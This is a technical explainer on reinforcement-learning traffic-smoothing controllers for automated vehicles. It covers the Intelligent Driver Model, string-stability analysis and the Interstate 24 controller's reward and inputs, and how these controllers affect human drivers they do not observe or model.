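# Learned driving controllers in human traffic: how they affect drivers they do not model

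## What the controller does and what it leaves out

An automated vehicle (AV) is a vehicle in which software controls at least the speed. Most AVs drive for the benefit of the people inside them, but a few experimental ones run controllers designed to improve traffic as a whole, for example by keeping a busy road flowing or reducing total fuel use. Some of these controllers are hand-written formulas. Others are learned policies, usually neural networks, which map observations to actions and are trained by trial and error in simulation. On the road, these AVs drive in mixed traffic, among people who never agreed to take part and whose behavior the designers can describe only crudely.

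### One car slows early

An AV might be driving in a dense motorway lane moving at 54 km/h, with a stop-and-go wave ahead of it. Such a wave, also called a phantom jam, is a band of slow traffic that moves backwards along a road without a crash or obstacle causing it. In *Math can help reduce traffic jams*, Herzallah (2026) gives the usual account of how one forms. A driver brakes slightly too much, the next reacts a little late and brakes harder, and so on until someone hundreds of metres back stops. Researchers have produced these waves on circular tracks. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) damped them on such a track with a single controlled car.

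An AV with some warning of a slowdown ahead can slow down less than its leader without adding delay. Suppose the car ahead is about to drop from 54 km/h to 18 for 20 seconds before returning to 54. An ordinary follower does the same and loses 200 metres compared with driving on at 54. The AV can instead drop to 36 km/h 20 seconds before its leader slows and stay there for 40 seconds. It also loses 200 metres, but its speed falls by only half as much. The gap to its leader grows by 100 metres in the first 20 seconds and shrinks by 100 metres in the next 20, so the AV ends up as far behind its leader as it would have been anyway. (This ignores the time it takes to change speed.)

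The driver directly behind slows down less, which is gentler and burns less fuel. But for 20 seconds, that driver is following a very slow car with an empty road ahead of it and can't see why it is going so slowly.

What the tenth driver back experiences depends on the nine drivers in between. If each of them slows a little more than the car ahead, a deep dip in speed would have reached the tenth driver as a full stop, while a shallow one may arrive as a mild slowdown. But the same nine drivers can also amplify the AV's own braking, so if the warning was wrong and no wave was coming, the AV has started one.

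A driver in the next lane may well move into the 100 metres of free road in front of the AV. This lane change, called a cut-in, uses up part of the AV's buffer, so the AV has to slow again to rebuild it, and everyone behind has to slow a second time. Lane changes also disturb the drivers around them, as Herzallah points out, and enough lane changes together make waves more likely.

All of this happens with very few AVs on the road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes an experiment on Interstate 24 near Nashville with an expected penetration rate (the share of vehicles that are automated) of 1 to 3%, or one AV for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles.

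Many more cars already have adaptive cruise control (ACC), a factory system that holds a set speed and a chosen gap to the vehicle ahead. Most ACC systems aim for a constant time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. People tend to keep a gap of 1 to 2 seconds, according to *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), and the international standard for ACC allows 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Automating the gap doesn't by itself smooth traffic. In one test the paper reviews, a 6 mph disturbance grew to 19 mph along a line of eight cars on ACC, and the last car fell below the speed at which its system could operate. Korbmacher and colleagues blame manufacturers' preference for a comfortable ride, which makes the systems slow to respond.

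### The formula that stands in for drivers

To train or test a controller in simulation, researchers need simulated people. They use a car-following model, a formula that gives a driver's acceleration from three quantities: speed, gap, and the speed of the vehicle ahead. In this field the most common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, described in 2000. In the form that most simulations of AVs use, it is

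$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0+\max\left(0,\; vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap, $\Delta v$ is the rate at which the driver is closing on the vehicle ahead, and $s^*$ is the gap the driver would like to have. The other symbols are fixed parameters. The table gives their values in two papers. *Flow* (2017) introduced a widely used framework for training traffic controllers, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller built for 100 cars on Interstate 24.

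| Parameter | Meaning | *Flow* | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s | 35 m/s |
| $T$ | time gap the driver wants | 1 s | 1.24 s |
| $s_0$ | distance kept when traffic is standing | 2 m | 2 m |
| $a$ | strongest acceleration | 1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| $b$ | braking the driver finds comfortable | 1.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how late the driver eases off when nearing $v_0$ | 4 | 4 |

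The first two terms in the square bracket make the driver speed up towards $v_0$, and the last makes the driver brake when the actual gap is smaller than the desired one. In steady traffic $\Delta v$ is zero, so the term containing it drops out and the driver keeps a time gap of about $T$ plus a couple of metres. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that this term holds braking within the comfortable limit $b$ in nearly all situations but lets the driver brake harder when the gap gets too small.

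With the values from Jang and colleagues, a driver in steady traffic at 15 m/s (54 km/h) stays about 21 metres behind the next car. If that car suddenly slows by 2 m/s, the desired gap jumps to about 30 metres and the formula gives a braking rate of 1.4 m/s², so a fairly small drop in speed ahead makes the driver brake noticeably.

The IDM is popular for good reason. Treiber and colleagues compared it with data from German motorways, where isolated stop-and-go waves travel upstream at about 15 km/h. They reproduced the main patterns of congestion qualitatively by varying only one parameter, the time gap. But they simulated identical drivers in a single lane, and wrote that a closer quantitative match would need different types of driver and vehicle. An IDM driver also reacts instantly, only to the car in front, and always in the same way.

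### How the policy learns

Reinforcement learning can train a driving policy without examples of good driving. The policy turns an observation (whatever the car can measure or receive) into an action. A simulator works out how the action affects the traffic, and a reward function scores each step. The training algorithm repeats this loop many times and adjusts the policy to raise the total score, usually counting later rewards slightly less.

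The controller that Jang and colleagues put on the road acted by choosing two settings for the car's own ACC, a maximum speed and one of three time gaps. Its observation included the car's speed, its current ACC settings, a yes-or-no signal for whether any vehicle was within about 80 metres ahead, and a target speed from a central server. The server supplied the warning assumed in the example above, but the warning was rough because it was based on average speeds across all lanes, over stretches of 500 to 800 metres, and arrived about three minutes late.

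The simulator modeled a single lane. The lead car replayed speeds recorded on a real drive on Interstate 24, the AV followed it, and 24 IDM drivers followed the AV. Jang and colleagues chose IDM parameters that make disturbances grow from car to car, because otherwise there would have been no waves to smooth.

The goal was better fuel economy for all the traffic. A single score for that at the end of a run is very hard to learn from, so training used a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the goal. At every step, it penalised the average fuel use of the AV and the vehicles behind it. Because a car can minimise its fuel use by stopping, the reward also penalised harsh acceleration, departures from the server's target speed, and gaps that were too small or too large.

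### Three ways of leaving drivers out

People who say that such a controller "does not model" human drivers could mean any of three things.

They may mean that the controller doesn't observe the drivers it affects. Nothing in the observation above comes from behind the car. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) calls this arrangement "vehicle control influencing traffic" and reserves "traffic control" for vehicles that also respond to what happens behind them. Without that feedback, the AV will drive the same way whether the fifth driver back is coasting or braking hard. Training can still take those drivers into account, and Jang and colleagues included the fuel use of 24 simulated followers in the reward. The resulting policy reflects what tends to happen behind the car in the simulator, but on the road it has no input showing whether the same thing is happening.

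Or they may mean that the training used a fixed formula in place of people. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) objects that drivers with different intentions can respond very differently to the same speeds and distances, which a deterministic model like the IDM can't capture. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), work on reinforcement learning has concentrated on the controlled vehicle and much less on producing varied behaviour in the traffic around it. A decent model of a typical driver may be enough to predict whether a wave shrinks on average over hundreds of cars, and the IDM's record on motorway data is some reason to think so. It's a much weaker basis for predicting what will happen to the particular person behind the AV, who may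 be tailgating or looking at a phone.

The last possible meaning is that the designers assume people will go on driving as they did before the AVs arrived. Simulations usually raise the penetration rate and leave the human-driver model unchanged, as *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023) notes. In that study, people drove the same route three times in a driving simulator, each time with a different share of AVs that followed closely and held their speed strictly. As the share rose, participants also followed more closely and varied their speed less. Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, also found shorter time gaps at higher penetration rates, but they measured the gaps on model drivers whose parameters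 they had fitted to 160 people in a driving simulator, so their result is weaker evidence that people themselves change. We can infer little from either result about how people would respond to a wave-smoothing car at a penetration rate of a few per cent, since they might copy its large gaps or learn to fill them.

Rear-facing sensors or messages from other cars would let the AV observe its followers, and richer driver models would help account for differences among drivers. Neither would reveal how people will behave after months of sharing the road with these cars. Any recording made before the AVs arrived, including the one used to develop the Interstate 24 controller, contains no data on this.

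### Which average, and whose harm

"Better traffic" could mean higher throughput (the number of vehicles passing a point per hour), higher mean speed, shorter travel time or lower fuel use, and a controller that improves one can worsen another. Throughput equals the density of cars on the road times their mean speed, so it can rise while mean speed falls if density increases enough. Travel time is closer to what drivers care about, and it includes time spent queuing before the stretch of road where researchers measure speed.

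The largest road trial of wave-smoothing AVs as of 2023, the 100-car one on Interstate 24, optimised mainly for fuel. Jang and colleagues' own simulations show that this can slow traffic. With 4% AVs and a stop-and-go wave, their controller for lower speeds cut fuel per mile by 18 to 23% and raised throughput by 2 to 3%, while mean speed fell by about 2%. In free-flowing traffic, the same controller saved 25 to 29% of the fuel by slowing traffic by 28 to 34%, which few drivers would accept, and the team switched to a different policy above 60 mph. Delay can also increase even when flow improves. Saljoqi and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of theirs in which partly automated cars raised flow by less than 0.3% and delay by 13 to 99%.

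Claims about harm also need care, because most statistics on AVs count crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and were rear-ended 40% less often. This is good evidence about crashes involving those cars, but the comparison wouldn't include a collision between two human drivers after an AV set off a traffic wave ten cars ahead.

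Delay is a separate harm that can increase while crashes decrease. *Automated driving to improve traffic safety and energy efficiency* (2026), in which the Finnish research organisation VTT summarises simulations for a European project, estimates that automating 30% of passenger cars would prevent 20% of fatal motorway accidents and lengthen travel times for all vehicles by 0 to 4%. Most people would accept that trade-off, but the delay also affects drivers who didn't buy an automated car.

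Induced braking is more serious than delay but less serious than a collision. It wastes fuel, reduces comfort, and leaves a driver with less margin for error. An AV can also lower its own risk by passing some of it to others. *Confident but incomplete*, a 2026 study of drivers at T-junctions, notes that very cautious driving may be the safest strategy for an AV but still frustrate the people around it and sometimes contribute to accidents. A failsafe, a hand-written rule that overrides the learned policy in an emergency, can also shift risk to others. In an earlier version of their controller, which set the acceleration directly, Jang and colleagues had the simulated car brake at 3 m/s² whenever it came too close to the vehicle ahead. This helps the AV avoid hitting that vehicle, but the driver behind has to react to braking that exceeds their own comfortable limit, which is 2 m/s² in the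 same simulation.

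## Theory: how a speed change grows or fades along a line of drivers

An AV's speed change can grow or shrink by the time it reaches the twentieth driver back, depending on how each driver in between reacts to the gap ahead, to how fast that gap is changing, and to their own speed. For small changes, a short algebraic calculation shows which will happen.

### From a driving rule to a gain

Any car-following model of the kind described above has the form

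$$\dot v = f(s, r, v)$$

where $s$ is the gap, $v$ is the driver's own speed and $r$ is the rate of change of the gap, which equals the speed of the vehicle ahead minus $v$. (So $r$ is the closing speed $\Delta v$ in the IDM with its sign reversed.) In steady traffic everyone drives at the same speed, no gap changes, and $f$ is zero.

Suppose the car ahead speeds up and slows down a little around that steady speed. As long as the changes stay small, $f$ is approximately linear, and only three slopes matter: $f_s$, $f_r$ and $f_v$, the sensitivities of acceleration to the gap, to the gap's rate of change and to the driver's own speed. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) points out that in any sensible driving rule, $f_s$ and $f_r$ are zero or positive and $f_v$ is zero or negative. A driver accelerates more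 when the gap is large or growing, and less when already going fast.

Let $u$ be the follower's departure from the steady speed, $u_\ell$ the leader's, and $y$ the departure of the gap from its steady value. Then

$$\dot u = f_s\,y + f_r\,(u_\ell-u) + f_v\,u, \qquad \dot y = u_\ell-u$$

If the leader's speed rises and falls in a regular wave with angular frequency $\omega$ (a period of $2\pi/\omega$ seconds), the follower settles into a wave of the same period but with a different size and a delay. Complex numbers keep track of size and delay together, and for a regular wave taking a derivative is the same as multiplying by $i\omega$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the ratio of the follower's wave to the leader's:

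$$\Gamma(i\omega)=\frac{u}{u_\ell}=\frac{f_s+i\omega f_r}{f_s-\omega^2+i\omega\,(f_r-f_v)}$$

The size of this ratio, $|\Gamma|$, is the gain. With a gain of 1.1, a leader who varies by 1 m/s either way produces a follower who varies by 1.1 m/s. Squaring it removes the complex numbers:

$$|\Gamma|^2=\frac{f_s^2+\omega^2 f_r^2}{(f_s-\omega^2)^2+\omega^2(f_r-f_v)^2}$$

The gain exceeds 1 when the top of this fraction is larger than the bottom. The bottom minus the top comes to

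$$\omega^2\left(\omega^2+\lambda\right), \qquad \lambda = f_v^2-2f_rf_v-2f_s$$

If $\lambda$ is zero or positive, no regular fluctuation grows from car to car. This property is called string stability, and it holds exactly when $f_v^2-2f_rf_v-2f_s\ge 0$. If $\lambda$ is negative, fluctuations with $\omega$ below $\sqrt{-\lambda}$ grow and faster ones fade. A string-unstable line of cars can therefore smooth out a quick dab on the brakes but amplify a slow surge. Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to a factory ACC system and found that it was string unstable, but that a moderately long line of such cars would still damp some disturbances.

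Drivers can overreact to a slowing leader because they lose some gap before they match its new speed. They want a shorter gap at lower speed, so some of that loss doesn't matter. But a driver who has lost more than that must drive more slowly than the leader for a while to regain the difference, and the next driver then sees a deeper dip in speed. A strong response to the closing rate (a large $f_r$) reduces the overreaction because the driver brakes before losing much gap. Wanting a long time gap also reduces it because the driver can lose more gap before having to regain any.

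### The Interstate 24 drivers, worked through

For the IDM with exponent 4, write $S=s_0+vT$ for the desired gap in steady traffic. The actual steady gap is slightly longer, and the three slopes follow from it:

$$s_e=\frac{S}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}}, \qquad f_s=\frac{2aS^2}{s_e^3}, \qquad f_r=\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}\;\frac{vS}{s_e^2}, \qquad f_v=-\frac{4a}{v_0}\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^3-\frac{2aTS}{s_e^2}$$

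With the values that Jang and colleagues used to train the Interstate 24 controllers, and a speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the steady gap is 14.4 metres. The slopes are $f_s=0.179$ per second squared, $f_r=0.556$ per second and $f_v=-0.226$ per second. Then

$$\lambda = 0.0510+0.2512-0.3575=-0.055$$

The line is string unstable, and every fluctuation with a period longer than about 27 seconds grows. The gain peaks at 1.0097 for a period of 40 seconds. This increase of about 1% per car is far too small to notice between two cars, but it compounds along the line.

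| Steady speed | $\lambda$ (per s²) | Periods that grow | Period that grows most | Peak gain per car | After 24 cars | After 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | −0.092 | over 21 s | 30 s | 1.010 | 1.26 | 2.6 |
| 10 m/s | −0.055 | over 27 s | 40 s | 1.010 | 1.26 | 2.6 |
| 15 m/s | −0.028 | over 37 s | 56 s | 1.005 | 1.14 | 1.7 |
| 20 m/s | −0.0002 | over 7 min | 10 min | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

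At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the line is almost exactly at the boundary between speed changes growing and fading, and at somewhat higher speeds the same drivers damp every speed change. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly chose IDM parameters for a related controller so that waves grow below 18 m/s. Lee, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Framework of Vehicle Dynamics, Instabilities, Energy Models, and Sparse Flow Smoothing*, derived the same stability test in different notation and looked for parameters that fail it in dense traffic.

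Modest changes to the parameters can eliminate the waves. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, identify the maximum acceleration $a$ as the parameter that most affects stability, and say that values above 1.5 m/s² make the IDM stable with nearly any plausible values of the other parameters. For the Interstate 24 drivers at 10 m/s, the threshold is higher, about 1.73 m/s². The formulas above imply that a larger comfortable braking rate $b$ is destabilising, although Zhou and colleagues list it as stabilising. The only slope that contains $b$ is $f_r$, which gets smaller as $b$ grows because a driver willing to brake hard can start braking later.

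*$\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\infty}$ stability analysis of heterogeneous traffic* (2016) uses IDM parameters estimated from data, with a mean time gap of 1.5 seconds and a mean $a$ of only 0.77 m/s², and finds that the average driver is unstable at half the free-road speed ($\lambda=-0.063$). The designers' choice of unstable drivers was therefore reasonable. How much a fluctuation grows per car is much less certain. At 1% per car, a fluctuation of 1 m/s at a steady 10 m/s would grow into a full stop only after about 240 cars. The ACC test mentioned earlier, in which a disturbance roughly tripled over eight cars, implies growth closer to 15% per car.

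### How much one AV must absorb

Each driver responds to the wave from the driver ahead, so the gains along a line multiply. *Information Flow Topology in Mixed Traffic* (2023) gives the stability condition for a whole stream as a product of the gains for each kind of vehicle, each raised to a power that reflects how common that kind is.

At a 4% penetration rate, each AV has 24 of the Interstate 24 drivers behind it. At 10 m/s, these drivers together multiply a 40-second speed fluctuation by 1.26, so the last of them sees a smaller fluctuation than the AV did only if the AV's own gain at that period is below 1/1.26, or 0.79. At a 1% penetration rate, with 99 drivers behind each AV, the gain would have to be below 0.39.

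*Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) defines *head-to-tail string stability* for a group of consecutive vehicles as having a smaller fluctuation at the tail than at the head at every frequency, so passing this test at one period isn't enough. Individual drivers inside the group may still amplify the fluctuation. If an AV only just meets the condition, the 24th driver is no worse off than if they had been directly behind the original disturbance, and drivers closer to the AV get a smoother ride than the 24th.

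The AV pays for a low gain with its gap. If it varies its speed less than its leader does, the difference has to go somewhere, and the equation $\dot y=u_\ell-u$ gives the amount. For a leader whose speed varies by $U$ either way, an AV with gain $g$ must let its gap vary by at least

$$\frac{(1-g)\,U}{\omega}$$

either way. With $U$ at 2 m/s and a period of 40 seconds, a gain of 0.79 needs 2.6 metres, a gain of 0.39 needs 7.8 metres, and holding a perfectly constant speed needs 12.7 metres.

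The first of those figures is small. An ordinary IDM driver's gap varies by 2.8 metres in the same wave, so the AV can offset 24 people without varying its gap more than a person does, but it has to time the variation differently. The human's gap is widest when the leader is going fastest, and has shrunk back to normal by the time the leader drops below the average speed. The ideal AV's gap is widest just as the leader drops below the average speed, so it has spare room to use up during the slow half of the wave. Real controllers react with some delay, so they need more variation than this minimum.

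Slower waves require a larger gap because the formula has $\omega$ in the denominator. A wave with a two-minute period requires three times as much gap as one with a 40-second period. *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* (2020) sets a minimum gap to avoid collisions and a maximum to avoid wasting road space, and shows that for a disturbance of a given size these two limits cap the number of human drivers a single AV can stabilise. Lichtlé and colleagues built such limits into their controller. At a steady 10 m/s, one hand-written rule makes the car brake if the gap falls to 14 metres, and another makes it accelerate if the gap reaches 120 metres. In their simulations, the larger gaps that AVs opened reduced throughput even when they were well below 120 metres.

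### Rings and open roads

Much of the optimism about smoothing traffic with very few AVs comes from circular tracks, where one controlled car has smoothed the flow of about twenty others. On a ring, the first car follows the last, which makes the problem easier in several ways.

One difference between a closed ring and an open road is that a whole number of wave cycles must fit around the ring, so the lags between successive drivers must add up to at least 360 degrees. In the Interstate 24 example at 10 m/s, only slow fluctuations grow, and in these each driver's speed lags the car ahead by less than 20 degrees of a cycle. These drivers would therefore form waves only on a ring with at least 19 cars. With fewer, they would settle to a steady speed, even though they are string unstable on a motorway. This difference disappears as the ring gets longer, and *Virtual Rings on Highways* proves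 that for infinitely many identical drivers, stability on a ring and string stability on a road are the same condition.

A ring also lets the AV act on the same disturbance repeatedly, because the disturbance returns to it every lap. If the AV removes slightly more than the human drivers add, the disturbance eventually dies out. On an open road, a disturbance passes the AV once and then continues through the drivers behind.

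The AV on a ring can also influence the car in front. If it slows down, the cars behind it slow too, and eventually so does the car it follows. *Virtual Rings on Highways* points out that an AV that tries this on a straight road falls behind. The number of cars and the length of the ring also fix the total gap between cars, and therefore the steady speed at which everyone could travel without waves. Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, use this in a simulated ring by tuning the controlled car's preferred speed to the density of vehicles. On a motorway, the right speed changes with the traffic, and the AV has to estimate it. According to *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025), this makes an earlier smoothing controller impractical, since its formula contains the steady speed.

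*Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proves that one AV can always stabilise a mixed ring, at least in the linear approximation, although it can't control the total gap. *Synthesis of Output-Feedback Controllers for Mixed Traffic Systems in Presence of Disturbances* (2021) proves that a controller on a single AV can stabilise mixed traffic on either a ring or an open road. In both theorems, "stabilise" means that all the cars eventually return to a steady speed after a disturbance. This is a weak guarantee on an open road. The Interstate 24 drivers all return to a steady speed after a single disturbance, with or without an AV, but the hundredth driver may nearly stop before doing so.

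*Virtual Rings on Highways* reports a negative result for string stability on an open road. If human drivers amplify fluctuations at some frequency, their combined gain grows without limit as the line gets longer, and no AV that responds only to traffic ahead can compensate unless it ignores its leader altogether. The method therefore always fails below some penetration rate. A more sensitive controller or a better forecast of the traffic ahead can lower the AV's own gain, and so lower that rate, but neither changes how much the drivers behind the AV amplify fluctuations.

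### Responding to the cars behind

An AV could also react to the people it affects. Let $T_F$ be the AV's response to its leader, $T_B$ its response to a vehicle $N$ places behind that reports its speed by radio, and $\Gamma^N$ the combined response of the $N$ human drivers. *Virtual Rings on Highways* derives the response of the whole group, from the AV's leader to the last car:

$$G=\frac{T_F\,\Gamma^N}{1-T_B\,\Gamma^N}$$

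An AV that responds only to traffic ahead, like the Interstate 24 controllers, has $T_B=0$, so $G$ is the plain product from the previous sections. With feedback from behind, the denominator can make $G$ smaller than that product. It can also come close to zero, in which case the AV and its followers amplify each other's speed changes. The AV and the drivers up to the reporting car form a closed loop like a ring (hence the paper's title), and the designer has to check separately that this loop is stable.

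In the paper's example, the feedback pulls the AV's speed towards that of the car ten places back. When the leader brakes, that car hasn't slowed yet, so the AV holds its speed a little longer. When the leader speeds up again, that car is still slow, so the AV accelerates more gently. This smooths the AV's speed, but its gap varies more than under ordinary ACC. In the simulation, the AV still stayed well clear of a collision.

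The simulated leader braked at 1 m/s² for 10 seconds and then recovered. When every fourth car was an automated vehicle (AV) that responded only to the traffic ahead, the last car slowed about as much as the leader. The last car slowed less in a group of twelve with a single AV that received speed feedback from one other car. In these simulations, the AV used 2 to 3% less energy than without feedback when the reporting car was at least five places back. The reporting car used 6 to 8% less when it was at least fourteen places back, which gives its driver a reason to take part.

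That is a good outcome for one braking event, but it isn't string stability. A separate part of the analysis fixed the AV's sensitivity to its own gap at a comfortable value and searched for settings of the other two sensitivities that would damp every frequency. It found some for short lines, but none with four human drivers behind the AV. With no vehicle ahead, the AV could stabilise ten human drivers. So the AV helps less in the dense traffic where waves form than when the road ahead of it is clear.

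### What the algebra leaves out

The theory above describes small, regular fluctuations along a single lane of drivers who never change. Real traffic differs in ways that matter particularly for AVs.

When a disturbance is large, the gain depends on its size. Cars can't drive backwards, so growth ends at a full stop. Drivers and vehicles have braking limits, and a driver who has reached the limit can no longer respond in proportion. Failsafes don't appear in the three slopes until the gap reaches the threshold, when the AV's behaviour changes completely. The controller that Jang and colleagues put on the road also switched between three time-gap settings. A rule that jumps has no slope at the jump, so a gain calculated for one setting leaves out the switch.

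String stability doesn't rule out collisions either, as *Leveraging Vehicle Connectivity and Autonomy to Stabilize Flow in Mixed Traffic Conditions* warns. The condition used here limits a fluctuation's overall strength over time, so a line that meets it may still briefly produce a dip in speed deeper than the original one. *Virtual Rings on Highways* notes that a different definition, based on the fluctuation's peak, is more relevant to safety but harder to analyse.

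**Differences between drivers** are easy to include in the formula because each driver contributes their own gain to the product, but the gains are hard to know. In the data behind the 2016 stability analysis, the time gap had a mean of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.57 seconds. Zhao and Yu (2025), in *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling*, fitted a car-following model to 40 people on a circular track and to several sets of recordings of cars with ACC. They found that two vehicles of the same kind could differ from each other more than the average human differed from the average automated car. An AV tuned to the average driver may be followed by several tailgaters, so a cautious designer would look for a controller that keeps the product below 1 across a range of plausible drivers.

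People are also inconsistent from one moment to the next, and this **randomness** may be the most serious problem for the theory. If every car amplifies fluctuations by the same factor, they grow slowly at first and then faster along the line. Zhou and colleagues review experiments with lines of 25 and 51 cars in which fluctuations instead grew quickly over the first cars and then levelled off. *Empirical analysis and simulation of the evolution concavity of traffic oscillations* (2015) simulates this pattern by giving each IDM driver a desired time gap that jumps at random between 0.5 and 2.4 seconds, about every seven seconds on average.

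The dispute is partly about why waves form. *Virtual Rings on Highways* attributes them to reaction time and gives its simulated drivers a 0.8-second delay. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of the 25-car experiment in which delay had a negligible effect on growth, and the outcome depended on the balance between random disturbances and drivers' efforts to adapt their speed. If that is right, an AV can do less than the multiplication suggests. Even if it drove at a perfectly constant speed, each of the 24 people behind it would add new fluctuations, so the figure of 0.79 would be necessary but not sufficient.

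**Lane changes** interrupt the multiplication of a speed change from driver to driver, because a cut-in starts a new disturbance partway along the line and a departure changes who follows whom. Lichtlé and colleagues added random cut-ins and departures to their single-lane simulation, with probabilities fitted to Interstate 24 data. When 4% of the vehicles were AVs, the AVs still reduced the waves, but by less than without lane changes.

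**Adaptation** would change the slopes. People in the driving-simulator studies tended to shorten their time gaps when AVs became common. If the Interstate 24 drivers shortened theirs from 1.24 seconds to 1 second, the peak gain at 10 m/s would rise from 1.010 to 1.016. After 100 cars the fluctuation would be 4.8 times its original size, up from 2.6. An AV would then need a gain below 0.69 to offset 24 drivers behind it, so barely meeting the old requirement would no longer be enough.

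## Simulation: training controllers against model drivers

An AV followed by 24 of the Interstate 24 drivers needs a gain below 0.79 to leave the last of them no worse off. Reinforcement learning can search for a way of driving that achieves this, but it needs millions of trials, which is why, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, the field relies so heavily on simulation. What the policy learns therefore depends on how the simulated drivers behave.

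### A recorded leader and 24 formulas

A full simulation of the motorway would have been slow and hard to calibrate, so Jang and colleagues used the single lane described earlier, where the lead car replayed a recorded drive and the AV and its 24 IDM followers drove behind it. An instrumented car had logged its own speed and the gap to the car ahead on a 14.5-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24, in traffic ranging from stopped to free-flowing.

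The waves that reach the AV are therefore real, which is the main strength of this design. But the first car brakes at the recorded moments whatever happens behind it, so the AV can't affect the cause of a jam or any driver ahead.

The formula determines how every car behind the AV moves. Jang and colleagues describe adding random noise to each driver's acceleration to set off waves, but their parameter table lists the noise's variance as zero. With those values, every disturbance in the lane starts with the recording or the AV, and the 24 drivers only pass it on and amplify it. This leaves out the randomness of real drivers discussed earlier, so the AV's job is probably easier in the simulator.

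Lichtlé and colleagues describe training in the most detail, for the earlier version that set the AV's acceleration directly. They used only four recordings, all with strong waves, because free-flowing traffic has no waves for the policy to smooth. Each run replayed a random 50-second piece of one recording, and the policy set a new acceleration every second. Training took about six hours on 90 processors, and they repeated it from several random starting points because some attempts converged on poor solutions.

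A 50-second run is short compared with the time a fluctuation takes to reach the last follower. With the IDM values given earlier and a speed of 10 m/s, a 40-second fluctuation takes about 1.4 seconds to pass from one driver to the next and about 33 seconds to reach the 24th. Only what the AV does in the first 17 seconds can change the last driver's fuel use before the run ends. The reward includes all 24 followers, but the first few count for more because the AV's actions reach them sooner.

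### How the policy improves

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), runs the current policy in the simulator, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. It also limits how much each adjustment changes the policy, so one misleading batch of runs can't undo earlier progress.

For the version that Jang and colleagues put on the road, the reward at each step was

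$$r_t = 1 - c_1a_t^2 - c_2\,(v_t-v_t^{\text{target}})^2 - \frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i - c_4 I_t$$

$a_t$ and $v_t$ are the AV's acceleration and speed, and $v_t^{\text{target}}$ is the speed that the central planner recommends. $E_t^i$ is the rate at which vehicle $i$ burns fuel, where vehicle 1 is the AV and the others are its followers. $I_t$ is 1 when the gap to the leader is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants $c_1$ to $c_4$ set the weight of each term.

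The human drivers count only through their fuel use in the sum. If the AV makes a follower brake hard, the penalty is the extra fuel that follower burns, divided by $n$. No term covers the follower's delay, discomfort or safety margin. Including the followers' fuel still made a difference, since earlier versions that counted only the AV's fuel did not reduce fuel use in the traffic as a whole.

The fuel model also affects what the policy learns. Detailed models have jumps where a car changes gear, and an optimiser can exploit the quirks of one gearbox. The team replaced them with smooth curves fitted to each class of vehicle, which is sensible for a mixed fleet. Under these curves, a car uses the least fuel over a given distance by holding a constant speed, so using less fuel in these simulations is nearly equivalent to driving at a steadier speed.

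### What the deployed policy received

The policies that the controller used below and above 60 mph (97 km/h) had slightly different inputs.

| Input | Below 60 mph | Above 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| AV's current speed | yes | yes |
| AV's past speeds | last 10 steps | no |
| AV's past accelerations | last 5 steps | last 6 steps |
| Speeds the policy recently requested | last 10 steps | no |
| Target speed from the planner | here and 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead | here only |
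| Largest gap the planner recommends | yes | yes |
| Whether a vehicle is within about 80 m ahead | yes | yes |
| Current speed and gap settings of the ACC | yes | yes |

On the road, ten steps lasted one second. As noted earlier, no input comes from behind the car.

The policy didn't receive the speed of the car in front or the distance to it either. Earlier versions did, but the team dropped these inputs so that the controller would run on nearly 100 cars instead of a few. The factory ACC still measured and used the distance, and training included a model of how the ACC would respond.

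This arrangement limits how the AV can smooth a wave. The policy only changes the ACC's maximum speed and time gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and the ACC brakes when the leader gets close. The policy can therefore smooth waves mainly when traffic speeds up. If the leader accelerates past the AV's maximum speed, a gap opens, which the AV can use up when the leader brakes again. The policy can also lower the maximum speed early if the planner reports slow traffic ahead.

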